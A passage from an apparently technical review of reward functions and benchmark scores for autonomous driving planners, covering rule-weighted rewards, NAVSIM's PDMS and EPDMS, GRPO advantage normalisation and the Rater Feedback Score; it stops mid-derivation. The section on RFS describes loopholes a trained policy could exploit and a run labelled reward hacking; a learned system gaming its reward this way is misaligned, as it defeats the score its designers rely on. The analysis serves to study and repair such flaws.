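Their theorem states that if $a > 2$ and every $\rho_i$ lies between $-a/2$ and $a/2$, a trajectory with a better rank always gets a higher reward. The proof compares two trajectories at the most important rule on which they differ, rule $k$:

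1. The trajectory that satisfies rule $k$ earns $a^{N-k+1}$ for it.
2. The other trajectory can at best satisfy all the less important rules, which earns $a + a^2 + \dots + a^{N-k}$. Because $a > 2$, this sum is less than $a^{N-k+1} - a$.
3. The first trajectory is therefore ahead by more than $a$. The average robustness can reduce that lead by at most $a$, because it always lies between $-a/2$ and $a/2$.

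The example's weights of 4 and 2 correspond to $a = 2$, which is just outside the theorem's conditions. The order still holds because progress varies by at most 1, while the rule weights separate the ranks by 2.

The weights grow quickly as rules are added. Veer and colleagues use $a = 2.01$, which gives weights from 2 to 66 for six rules. With twenty rules, the top weight would be more than a million. A learning algorithm would then have difficulty detecting differences in the minor rules.

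The planner improves its trajectory by following the slope of the reward, but a step function has no useful slope. Veer and colleagues therefore replace each step with a steep S-shaped curve, the sigmoid of $c\rho_i$, where $c$ is a large constant. The theorem covers only the version with steps, and with the sigmoid the order can fail close to a rule's boundary.

Suppose there are two rules, no collision and no line crossing, with $a = 2.01$ and $c = 30$, the values that Veer and colleagues use to illustrate the function. One trajectory narrowly avoids a collision ($\rho_1 = 0.01$) but clearly crosses the line ($\rho_2 = -0.5$). Another narrowly fails to avoid a collision ($\rho_1 = -0.01$) but stays well behind the line ($\rho_2 = 0.5$). With steps, the first trajectory scores higher, 3.8 against 2.3. With smooth curves, it scores lower, 2.1 against 4.0, because near zero the curve gives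 both trajectories about half of the reward for avoiding a collision. The smooth reward therefore favours keeping a clear margin from a collision, but when the margin is small, it no longer guarantees that a trajectory that avoids a collision scores higher than one that doesn't.

The planner first scores 7,776 coarse trajectories, built from combinations of two accelerations and three steering angles, and then refines the best one. In highway-env, Veer and colleagues gave it six rules, in this order: avoid collisions, don't cross the solid line, don't cross the dashed line, end up aligned with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less.

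Their scenarios resemble the example. When the car was going too fast to stop behind a stationary car and there was a gap in the next lane, it crossed the dashed line. When another vehicle closed the gap, the car crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped, which broke only the minimum-speed rule. The same settings worked in all these situations, and each plan took about a tenth of a second to compute.

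Veer and colleagues tested the planner in six scenarios, gave it the future movements of the other vehicles and did not compare it with any other method. The results are good evidence that the method is practical, but only weak evidence that it is better than the alternatives.

The tie-breaker can also introduce a preference that nobody chose. On an empty road, the car can satisfy all six rules at any speed from 2 to 15 m/s, so the average robustness determines the speed. If both speed rules use the same scale, this average is highest at 8.5 m/s, the midpoint, which leaves the most room on either side. To make the car drive faster, the tie-breaker would have to include a reward for progress, as it does in the example.

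### Gates

A gate multiplies the score instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so a gate of 0.5 makes crossing the line worthwhile only if it more than doubles progress. B raises progress from 0.2 to 0.9, which is more than enough. A slower detour with a progress of 0.3 would score 0.15, less than A.

If the line gate is 0 instead of 0.5, B scores 0 and ties with C, so the score no longer favors crossing a line over crashing. This does no harm while A is available, but if the car is going too fast to stop, the planner has to choose between B and C. Gates of zero work well for ruling out trajectories when an acceptable one exists, but badly for choosing the least bad one when none does.

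Multiplying the gates by progress alone has a similar flaw. If A made no progress, it would score 0 and tie with the crash too. This is a good reason to multiply the gates by an average of several terms instead, so that a safely stopped car keeps some of its score.

### When a collision is only possible

So far the planner has known what each trajectory leads to. Suppose instead that there is just enough room for C to squeeze past the obstacle within its lane, with some chance of hitting it. If the planner maximises the expected score, it prefers squeezing past to stopping whenever the risk of a collision is below these levels:

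- 80% with the weighted sum or the gates
- 20% with the rule weights
- 7% with the ordered cases

The rule weights rank avoiding a collision first, yet the planner would accept a collision risk of almost one in five to make more progress. The theorem guarantees the order of known outcomes, but decisions under uncertainty depend on how far apart the scores are. Getting past gains 0.8 points, while a collision loses 4 under the rule weights and 11 under the cases. Veer and colleagues leave uncertainty about other vehicles' behavior to future work.

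*Driving on Registers* (2026) writes NAVSIM's scores in a general form that raises each gate to a power, which gives another way to adjust the acceptable risk. The power has no effect when a gate is 0 or 1, but it matters when a neural network predicts a value in between for a candidate trajectory. For example, a power of 5 lowers a predicted value of 0.9 for avoiding a collision to 0.59. In the earlier example, it would lower the acceptable risk from 80% to about 28%.

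### NAVSIM's scores: PDMS and EPDMS

The best-known driving score of this kind is NAVSIM's PDMS. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

and that of its successor, the extended score EPDMS, as

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

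Every subscore lies between 0 and 1:

| Subscore | Used in | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Both, as a gate | 0 for a collision that is the car's fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | Both, as a gate | 1 if the car's whole outline stays in the drivable area, otherwise 0 |
| Driving direction (DDC) | EPDMS, as a gate | 0, 0.5 or 1, with lower values for driving the wrong way |
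| Traffic lights (TLC) | EPDMS, as a gate | 0 for a violation, otherwise 1 |
| Progress (EP) | Both, weight 5 | Distance along the route as a share of a safe maximum, up to 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Both, weight 5 | 1 if it stays above about 0.9 seconds, otherwise 0 |
| Comfort (C, or HC in EPDMS) | Both, weight 2 | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits, otherwise 0 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | EPDMS, weight 2 | 0 for driving too far from the centreline for an extended time, otherwise 1; not applied at intersections |
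| Extended comfort (EC) | EPDMS, weight 2 | 0 if acceleration or jerk differs too much between successive plans, otherwise 1 |

*NAVSIM* ignores some collisions, such as those that happen while the planner's car is stationary. The other cars follow their recorded paths, so they would drive into a stopped car that the real drivers would have avoided.

Suppose A and B keep a safe time to collision and all three trajectories are comfortable. Under PDMS, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.96, because no subscore covers solid lines. If C hits a static object, it loses the points for time to collision as well and gets 0.29. If C hits another car, it gets 0.

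Time to collision has the same weight as progress, so sacrificing it for progress can never raise the score. Comfort has 40% of the weight of progress, so harsh driving raises the score if it increases progress by more than 0.4. A stationary car can score 7/12, or about 0.58, from time to collision and comfort.

The progress subscore is measured relative to a safe maximum, which comes from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner on which the score is modelled. A's score therefore depends on whether PDM-Closed finds a way past the obstacle. If PDM-Closed would also stop behind it, A gets the full progress score and ties with B at 1.

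*Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added subscores for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because the original ones missed some unsafe behaviour, and EPDMS includes all three. Suppose B's detour takes it into the oncoming lane, so that it gets 0.5 for driving direction and 0 for lane keeping. B's EPDMS is then 0.42 and A's is 0.75, so the additional terms reverse their order.

Another feature of EPDMS can reverse the ranking again. If the human driver in the recording also failed a subscore, the planner gets a 1 for it. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce false penalties. If the human made the same detour around the obstacle, B's score rises to 0.97 and it beats A. The exemption is a sensible way to allow for situations where breaking a rule is normal, without having to list them. But it ignores how serious the violation was. If the human briefly drifted over the line,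 a planner that drives much further into the oncoming lane could escape the penalty. The exemption also works only in recorded scenes, because a car on the road has no human trajectory to compare against.

EPDMS results can be hard to compare for three reasons:

- *DriveFuture* (2026) distinguishes scores computed before and after a fix to the human exemption in the official software.
- *Latent-WAM++* (2026) drops extended comfort from scenes where it cannot be computed, which reduces the sum of the weights from 16 to 14.
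- Some tests have two stages. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, the second stage scores the planner in artificial follow-up scenes and gives more weight to those near the end of its first trajectory. The final score is the product of the two stages. A planner with 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second gets 0.72, which looks much worse than a single-stage score of 0.9.

Even for PDMS, the average subscores in a results table do not determine the average score. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to them, because the evaluator computes the score separately for each scene. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a PDMS of 92.8 for its planner, but putting the planner's average subscores into the formula gives 91.2. The reported score is higher, probably because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores 0 cannot lose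 more points. This gap of 1.6 points is larger than the planner's 1.1-point lead over the next best planner in the comparison.

Zeros also make training harder. Li and colleagues scored 8,192 possible trajectories in each training scene and found the scores heavily skewed towards zero, so they had to sample the rare good trajectories more often. They also point out that a zero can have different causes, such as a collision or a stationary car. The stationary car does not fit the PDMS formula, since it can get 0.58, but hitting a car and leaving the drivable area do both give 0. Li and colleagues therefore train on the separate subscores as well as the total. They also replace the single values for time to collision and drivable area with values for every time step, so the model can learn when a trajectory goes wrong.

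### Keeping the factors above a floor

*Beyond Policy Support* avoids most zeros by giving its factors a minimum. If a 3.2-second stretch of driving contains no collision or serious departure from the road, the reward for each step is

$$r = p \times f_{\text{area}} \times f_{\text{centre}} \times f_{\text{direction}} \times f_{\text{speed}} \times f_{\text{TTC}} \times f_{\text{comfort}} - c_{\text{area}} - c_{\text{TTC}}$$

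where $p$ is progress along the route. Driving backwards counts as zero progress, and distance beyond what the speed limit allows earns nothing extra. The comfort factor lies between 0.5 and 1 and the others between 0.1 and 1. The factor for time to collision, for example, changes between 0.5 and 3 seconds and is constant outside that range. The two subtracted terms add a penalty when the car gets close to a serious violation, such as a time to collision below 0.95 seconds.

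If one factor could fall to 0, every speed would earn the same reward while it stayed there, and there would be no incentive to keep moving. With the floor, moving forward still earns a tenth of the usual reward, so driving out of a bad position earns more than staying stuck in it.

If the line factor in the example is 0.1, B scores 0.09, which is below A at 0.2 but well above C, which gets the fixed −5 for a collision. This avoids the tie between B and C that a gate of zero creates. But the floor offers less protection when several things go wrong at once. With all six factors at their minimum, the product is 0.000005, which leaves almost none of the reward for progress.

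The paper compares a policy trained to imitate human drivers with one also trained on this reward. In nuPlan's simulator, adding the reward raised the score in all three tests in which other cars reacted to the planner, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. In the three tests with recorded traffic, it raised one score by 0.3 points and lowered the others by 0.4 and 1.2. The larger and more consistent gains came after adding a constraint that kept the policy close to interactions seen in the data. The reward seems reasonable, but these results are little evidence for the value of its individual parts, and the paper does not compare versions with and without the floor.

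### Penalising risk before a collision

A time-to-collision factor lowers the reward before any collision occurs, whereas many reinforcement learning rewards penalise only the collision itself. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2024 review of driving rewards, adds a separate term for risk.

Their reward combines ordered cases with a weighted sum. If the episode ends in a collision, off the road or at the goal, only that event counts. Otherwise the reward is the sum of these terms:

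| Term | Weight | Range before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a traffic rule | 1 | −1 or 0 |
| Progress | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Risk | 1 | −1 to 0 |
| Driving style: desired speed and lane position | 0.25 | about −1 to 0 |
| Comfort | 0.0625 | −1 to 0 |

The weights fall by a factor of four from one level to the next, but unlike the rule weights of Veer and colleagues, they do not guarantee a strict order. Most of the terms vary continuously, so a large improvement in driving style can outweigh a small loss of progress. Abouelazm and colleagues give progress a high weight because a policy with little reward for progress might learn never to move.

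The risk term has two equal parts. The first depends on the size of the gap to another vehicle or obstacle. The second also considers how fast the vehicles are moving. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework that calculates the distance needed to avoid a collision in the worst case. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, the required distance is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\, a_{\text{brake}}}$$

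This assumes that the car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ during a reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes gently at $a_{\text{brake}}$. With the paper's values of $\rho = 0.3$ s, $a_{\text{acc}} = 6$ m/s² and $a_{\text{brake}} = 4$ m/s², the distance is 5.7 m at 4 m/s and 2.7 m at 2 m/s. Slowing down therefore shrinks the danger zone, so the policy benefits from braking well before impact.

A curve converts the gap into a penalty, which is 1 at contact and falls to 0.06 at the required distance straight ahead:

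$$P_{\text{risk}} = \left[ \left(\frac{g_x}{r_x}\right)^{P_x} + \left(\frac{g_y}{r_y}\right)^{P_y} + 1 \right]^{-4}$$

Here $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the gaps between the vehicles lengthways and sideways, $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the required distances, and the powers $P_x$ and $P_y$ are 2 or 4, depending on the situation. Each gap is the distance between the vehicles' centres in that direction minus their average length or width, so it can be negative. For a car directly ahead, the sideways gap is about −2 m, and squaring it would make the penalty almost vanish, even at contact. Anyone copying the printed formula should therefore prevent negative gaps. For vehicles on crossing paths, the speed-dependent part uses time to collision instead, with a penalty that starts at 7 seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

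Abouelazm and colleagues trained three policies in CARLA and tested them at intersections without traffic lights. The first used only traffic rules and progress, the second added driving style and comfort, and the third added risk. These are the results at the lowest and highest traffic densities:

| Outcome | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, light traffic | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
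| Off the road, light traffic | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Reached the goal, light traffic | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Collision, dense traffic | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Off the road, dense traffic | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Reached the goal, dense traffic | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

According to the abstract, collisions fell by 21% on average. This matches the drop in percentage points between the second and third policies across all three densities, from about 51% of episodes to 30%. In relative terms, the risk term cut collisions by about 40%. But the car also left the road far more often, which offset nearly half of the reduction in collisions, so the share of episodes that ended in either kind of failure fell by about 11 points.

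The increase is surprising because the penalty for leaving the road is always 50, while the penalty for a collision is between 25 and 50, depending on speed. One possible explanation is that the risk term penalises the policy at every step near another vehicle, while the off-road penalty applies only once the vehicle leaves the road. Steering away from traffic would then reduce the risk penalty immediately, even if it led to the off-road penalty later. If that is right, the off-road penalty has the same weakness that the risk term was meant to fix for collisions, and a penalty that begins before the road edge, like the one Lu and colleagues used, might help.

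The experiment supports adding a risk term to this reward, but it doesn't test the hierarchy, because all three policies used the same cases and weights. The improvement is large but starts from a very weak baseline, and even the best policy collided in about a fifth of episodes in light traffic.

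## Training a planner by comparing sampled trajectories

Many recent planners first learn to imitate human drivers and then train on a score such as PDMS. The second stage often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed to train language models in mathematics. For each scene, GRPO compares several trajectories from the policy and reinforces the better ones. Because only the comparison within the scene counts, a piecewise score can have quite different effects from those its designer intended.

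### One update, step by step

1. The policy samples a group of $G$ trajectories for one scene, often eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The reward function scores each trajectory, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trajectory's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

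4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that trajectories with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

To limit each change, GRPO stops counting a trajectory once its probability has moved by about 20% in the intended direction. A penalty usually also keeps the policy close to a reference policy, such as the imitation-trained model it started from. Older methods train a second network to predict the return and compare each outcome with the prediction. GRPO compares each outcome with the group's mean instead, which is simpler and avoids errors from bad predictions.

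### What the division does to a jump

Suppose three of four sampled trajectories hit another car and the fourth scores 0.8. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so the advantages are −0.58 for each crash and 1.73 for the safe trajectory. In another scene, all four trajectories are safe but one gets slightly further, and the rewards are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The standard deviation is 0.004, and the advantages are again −0.58 and 1.73. The advantages don't reflect the size of the jump in reward between a crash and a safe trajectory, so GRPO reinforces a gain of 0.01 as strongly as avoiding a crash.

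A harsher collision penalty doesn't bring it back. Here are the advantages when one of four trajectories crashes, two score 0.8 and one scores 0.9:

| Reward for the crash | Crash | Safe, 0.8 | Safe, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.72 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| −10 | −1.73 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The push against crashing is almost the same in both rows, but the gap between the safe trajectories shrinks from 0.28 to 0.02. Within a group, a very large penalty mainly hides differences between acceptable ways of driving.

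The division can even train a policy towards a lower average score. Suppose assertive driving scores 0.92 and careful driving 0.90 in nine out of ten scenes, but in the tenth, assertive driving crashes and scores 0 while careful driving still scores 0.90. Careful driving has the better average, 0.90 against 0.83. If half the trajectories in each group are assertive and half are careful, every advantage is 1 or −1, so each of the nine scenes moves the policy towards assertive driving as strongly as the tenth moves it towards careful driving. If the policy can't distinguish the tenth scene from the others, it becomes more assertive.

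If every trajectory in a group fails the same gate, every reward is 0 and the group provides no training signal. (Implementations typically add a small constant to the standard deviation, so the advantages come out as 0 instead of causing a division-by-zero error.) If each sample has a probability $p$ of passing, a group of $G$ samples contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. For a manoeuvre that the policy manages 5% of the time, that is 34% with eight samples and 56% with sixteen. The policy could learn from groups with no successes if the reward still varied after a failure, for example by penalising a car more the further it leaves the road.

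### Removing the division

Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, ran into this problem in nuPlan. Their reward multiplies gates for collisions and the drivable area by a weighted sum of comfort, speed-limit and progress terms. After imitation training, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so most of the training signal came from small differences in comfort and other secondary terms. They still subtracted the mean but divided by a fixed constant instead of the standard deviation. In the two four-trajectory examples above, this change makes the training signal 80 times as strong in the scene with crashes as in the one without.

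Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, found the same weakness on NAVSIM. Their planner, NoRD, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and text into driving actions. They trained it on only 80,000 examples, without the written reasoning that many such models learn from, and expected reinforcement learning to compensate. GRPO raised its PDMS by only half a point.

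To find out why, Rawal and colleagues sampled eight trajectories for each training scene and recorded the mean and spread of the scores. Scenes with a mean of at least 0.8 had little spread, because the policy reliably handled easy tasks such as driving straight at a constant speed. A few very hard scenes, with means of 0.15 or less, also had little spread, because the policy nearly always failed. Most scenes were in between, with means from about 0.2 to 0.65 and a large spread. A large spread is expected from a score with gates, since a sharp turn might score 0.9 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails.

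During GRPO training, the number of scenes with mid-range scores hardly changed, while the number with scores near 1 grew. Rawal and colleagues call this *difficulty bias*, a term from research on language models. The division gives every group with any variation the same spread of advantages, so GRPO doesn't push harder in the easy scenes. The bias is that hard scenes get no more weight although they have far more score to gain.

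Their remedy was Dr. GRPO, an existing variant that subtracts the mean and leaves out the division. Apart from a constant factor, its advantage is the same as that of Tang and colleagues. The two papers report similar effects (all scores are out of 100, and higher is better):

| Training | *Plan-R1*: collisions | *Plan-R1*: progress | *Plan-R1*: nuPlan score | NoRD: collisions | NoRD: progress | NoRD: PDMS |
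|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.8 | 91.6 | 85.6 | 96.5 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| With GRPO | 93.9 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 91.9 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Without the division | 97.3 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 97.6 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

In both cases, GRPO increased progress and made collisions more common, even though the reward was zero after a collision. Without the division, the collision subscore rose above its starting value and the total score was higher. NoRD also kept most of its gain in progress. Two teams found this with different planners and simulators, which is fairly convincing evidence that the division caused the problem.

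The size of the effect in NoRD is less certain. The Dr. GRPO run also set different limits on how far probabilities could rise and how far they could fall, and had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the GRPO run had different settings, they could explain part of the 8.4-point gap. The effect also depends on the starting policy. Rawal and colleagues point out that AutoVLA, which started from training on more than 212,000 examples and reasoning data, improved by 9% with ordinary GRPO. A stronger policy crashes less often in training, so fewer of its groups have a large spread in reward.

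Dr. GRPO doesn't help with groups in which every sample fails, and Rawal and colleagues say it is still imperfect. It also makes the scale of the reward important again. With ordinary GRPO, lowering the reward for a collision from 0 to −10 has little effect on the training signal against crashing. With Dr. GRPO, the same change makes that signal about thirteen times as strong in the example with one crash.

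### A score built from human ratings

Computing PDMS requires knowing the positions and movements of other road users, which are hard to determine for, say, a flock of birds. PDMS is also 0 for a car that briefly leaves the road to avoid an accident. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) for such situations, along with a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare scenes such as construction zones and animals on the road.

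For each scored scene, trained raters pick three possible five-second trajectories, at least one of them acceptable, and rate each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several problems occur together.

RFS then compares the planner's trajectory with the rated ones at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular acceptance region around it:

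| Moment | Ahead or behind | To either side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4 m | 1 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

These are the sizes at speeds of 11 m/s and above. Below 1.4 m/s they are half as large, and in between they grow linearly with speed. If the planner's position differs from the rated one by $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ lengthways and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ sideways, and the region extends $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$, a trajectory rated $s$ contributes

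$$s \times 0.1^{\max(e-1,\;0)}, \qquad e = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Inside the region, the contribution equals the full rating. Outside, it falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the region's size. RFS takes the highest contribution at each of the two moments, averages them, and raises the result to 4 if it is lower.

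Suppose the car is driving fast, one trajectory is rated 10 and the other two are too far away to matter:

| Distance behind at 3 s and 5 s | Score at 3 s | Score at 5 s | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m and 6 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 m and 9 m | 10 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 5 m and 12 m | 5.6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 20 m and 40 m | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The score does not jump at the edge of the region, but it falls steeply beyond it. At 3 seconds, being one metre too far behind, or 25 cm too far to the side, lowers the score by 4.4 points. The score then levels off at a floor of 4. A plan that just misses the acceptable range can get the same 4 as one that turns right when every rated trajectory turns left. Even a plan that closely follows a trajectory rated 2 gets a 4, so RFS does not distinguish dangerous plans from merely unusual ones.

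GRPO gets no signal from a group whose samples all fall inside the same acceptance region or are all at the floor, because the reward is flat in each region.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes the public benchmark's final score as the mean of eleven category scores, so a scene in a small category counts for more than one in a large category. NoRD, trained with Dr. GRPO on RFS, averages 7.71. Its category scores range from 6.5 for hand-picked difficult scenes to 8.3 for single-lane manoeuvres.

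Xu and colleagues argue that RFS is also a good training reward. Poutine, a planner trained on RFS with GRPO, improved more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the human driver's path. This is some evidence for RFS, but the two planners also learned from different datasets, which could also explain the difference.

### Two loopholes in RFS

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) identifies two ways a policy could exploit RFS during training. The score depends only on the plan's positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan could swerve after one second and still get full marks if it returns in time. The score also uses the best match among the rated trajectories, so a policy could learn to aim for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match in the training scenes, without learning what made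 it good. There may be a third loophole, because the score finds the best match separately at each time, which lets a plan match one rated trajectory at 3 seconds and a different one at 5.

Their training reward checks the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. It also replaces the maximum with a weighted average. If trajectory $p$ has the rating $y_p$, and $d_p$ is the decay factor from the RFS formula (1 inside the region and less outside), the score at each moment is

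$$\sum_p w_p\, y_p\, d_p, \qquad w_p = \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}$$

This weighting is called a *softmax*. A larger $\tau$ gives more of the weight to the highest rating. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy cannot change them by moving closer to a particular trajectory.

For example, take trajectories rated 10, 8 and 4, with $\tau = 0.3$. The weights are 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. A plan that matches only the best trajectory gets 5.8, and one that matches only the second gets 2.6, whereas ordinary RFS would give them 10 and 8. The repaired score therefore rewards matching the best trajectory over the second much more strongly. It also creates a new incentive to compromise between them, since a plan that lies where their regions overlap gets 8.4, more than a plan that matches the best trajectory alone. Such a compromise may be harmless when the two trajectories are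 similar, but raters never judged it.

Lu, Huang and colleagues trained on 338 scenes and tested on 100 others with the standard RFS. These are the highest test scores that each version reached:

| Combining the ratings | Checks at 3 and 5 s | Checks at 1 to 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 7.99 | 7.97 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 8.15 | 8.13 |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.3$ | not reported | 8.21 |
| Plain average | not reported | 7.83 |

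The softmax raised the score by about 0.16, while the extra checks made no real difference. But the test scores plans only at 3 and 5 seconds, so it could not detect improvements at other times. A fair test of the extra checks would measure how the plans behave between the scored times. The gain from the softmax is more believable, although it is small. Choosing both $\tau$ and the best training checkpoint from the same 100 scenes probably inflates the results.

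The repairs don't prevent every problem. In one run, the policy sampled only the type of manoeuvre that a classifier predicted for each scene, and its score on the training scenes kept rising while its test score fell. Lu, Huang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but with so few training scenes it could equally be overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

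Lu, Huang and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing what the policy samples. A policy trained on one human trajectory per scene tends to propose near copies of it, which often get almost the same RFS. The researchers therefore trained the policy to follow eight basic intents, including turning, changing lanes, accelerating and slowing down, and put two samples of each into every group. This version's RFS rose from about 7.7 to 8.21. Versions that used groups of the same size but a single intent reached between 7.73 and 7.99.

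### Rewarding progress first and safety second

A reward can also widen the range of samples if it changes during training. In *run-then-walk*, a schedule that Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, the policy first trains on PDMS. Once progress stops improving, a different reward takes over:

$$R_{\text{walk}} = \begin{cases} \text{NC} + \text{DAC} + R_{\text{end}}, & \text{NC} > 0 \text{ and } \text{DAC} > 0 \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

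NC and DAC are the PDMS subscores for collisions and the drivable area. $R_{\text{end}}$ compares the end of the plan with the end of the human driver's trajectory:

$$R_{\text{end}} = 1 - \eta \min\left(K,\; \max\left(0,\; \left\lfloor \frac{d - 2\Delta}{\Delta} \right\rfloor + 1\right)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two endpoints, the sum of the differences along the two axes. The brackets mean rounding down, and $K$ is $1/\eta$ rounded down. With the published values of $\Delta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the reward is 1 for distances below 20, drops by 0.2 at 20 and every 10 after that, and reaches 0 at 60.

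If these distances are in metres, the steps are very wide. A car at 10 m/s covers 40 m in the four seconds of a NAVSIM plan, so it could stop 19 m short of the human driver without losing any reward. A plan that passes the gate gets at least 1.5 and one that fails gets 0, a much larger jump than any of the steps. Despite its purpose, the gate passes plans that collide with a static object, which get an NC of 0.5.

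Ye and colleagues explain the order of the stages by noting that the policy trained by imitation drives safely but stops short of where a human would. If training starts with the safety reward, the policy explores only cautious variations of this behaviour, and progress improves slowly. Starting with PDMS leads it to discover faster trajectories, many of them unsafe, and the second stage can then remove the unsafe ones. To preserve the gain in progress, the second stage penalises deviation from the first-stage policy rather than from the original imitation model.

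They tested the order with AutoDrive-P³, a planner from their own earlier work that used a safety-first schedule:

| Training | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety reward only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 81.5 | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 85.4 | 94.0 | 85.9 |
| Safety first | 98.9 | 97.7 | 83.7 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
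| Run-then-walk | 98.6 | 97.3 | 88.9 | 95.5 | 91.8 |

Run-then-walk has the highest PDMS and needed five passes through the training data instead of ten. Its advantage over the safety-first schedule comes entirely from progress, which is higher than the human drivers' 87.5. All three safety subscores are slightly lower, and the shortfall in the collision subscore grows from 1.1 to 1.4 points. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one accepts how PDMS weighs progress against safety.

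The pattern was reversed for ReCogDrive, a planner whose original training already favoured progress. Its safety improved and its progress fell slightly, while its PDMS rose from 90.6 to 91.0. Ye and colleagues also varied the safety terms in the second stage. With only the drivable-area term, AutoDrive-P³ reached a PDMS of 91.5, and adding the collision term raised it to 91.8. Adding the time-to-collision term improved safety but reduced progress by two points, and PDMS fell to 91.2.

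A simplified model shows why the second stage should restore safety. Suppose an update maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from its reference. If every plan that passes the gate earns at least $\gamma$ more than every plan that fails, the update multiplies the odds of passing by at least $e^{\gamma/\beta}$. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a policy that passes 90% of the time would improve to at least 97.6%. Ye and colleagues use this model to explain the direction of training, not to guarantee the result, since real GRPO works with small groups and rescaled rewards. The explanation also requires the first stage to produce some safe plans, because a group in which every plan fails the gate provides no signal about safety.

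Most puzzlingly, training on PDMS alone lowered PDMS from 87.8 to 85.7. Ye and colleagues attribute this to progress being the easiest part of the score to improve. But if the policy lost more reward on safety than it gained from progress, its total reward would fall, so ease alone doesn't explain why training kept going in that direction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain it, as in the example with ten scenes. The same combination of more progress and more collisions appeared in *Plan-R1* and NoRD.

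The division may also help explain why the second stage works. Under PDMS, a group of safe plans that differ slightly in progress produces full-sized advantages. Under the stepped reward, most such plans tie, so the group provides no training signal unless other reward terms differ, and groups that mix safe and unsafe plans dominate training. If this is right, training on PDMS with Dr. GRPO might achieve much of the same benefit in a single stage. Comparing the two approaches would show whether the order of the rewards matters in itself or mainly compensates for the division.

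## What a planner does inside and at the edge of a threshold

On the passing side of a threshold, a planner can drive more roughly without a penalty. It also has no reason to keep its distance from the threshold if driving close to it brings a gain elsewhere, such as more progress. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined how planners use this freedom. It compared published planners before and after optimisation for a driving score, and measured behaviour that the score ignores or captures only coarsely.

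### How strongly a score responds to a behaviour

Let $D$ be a measured behaviour, such as the strongest jerk on a trajectory, let $c = h(D)$ be the subscore computed from it, and let $S$ be the total score. By the chain rule,

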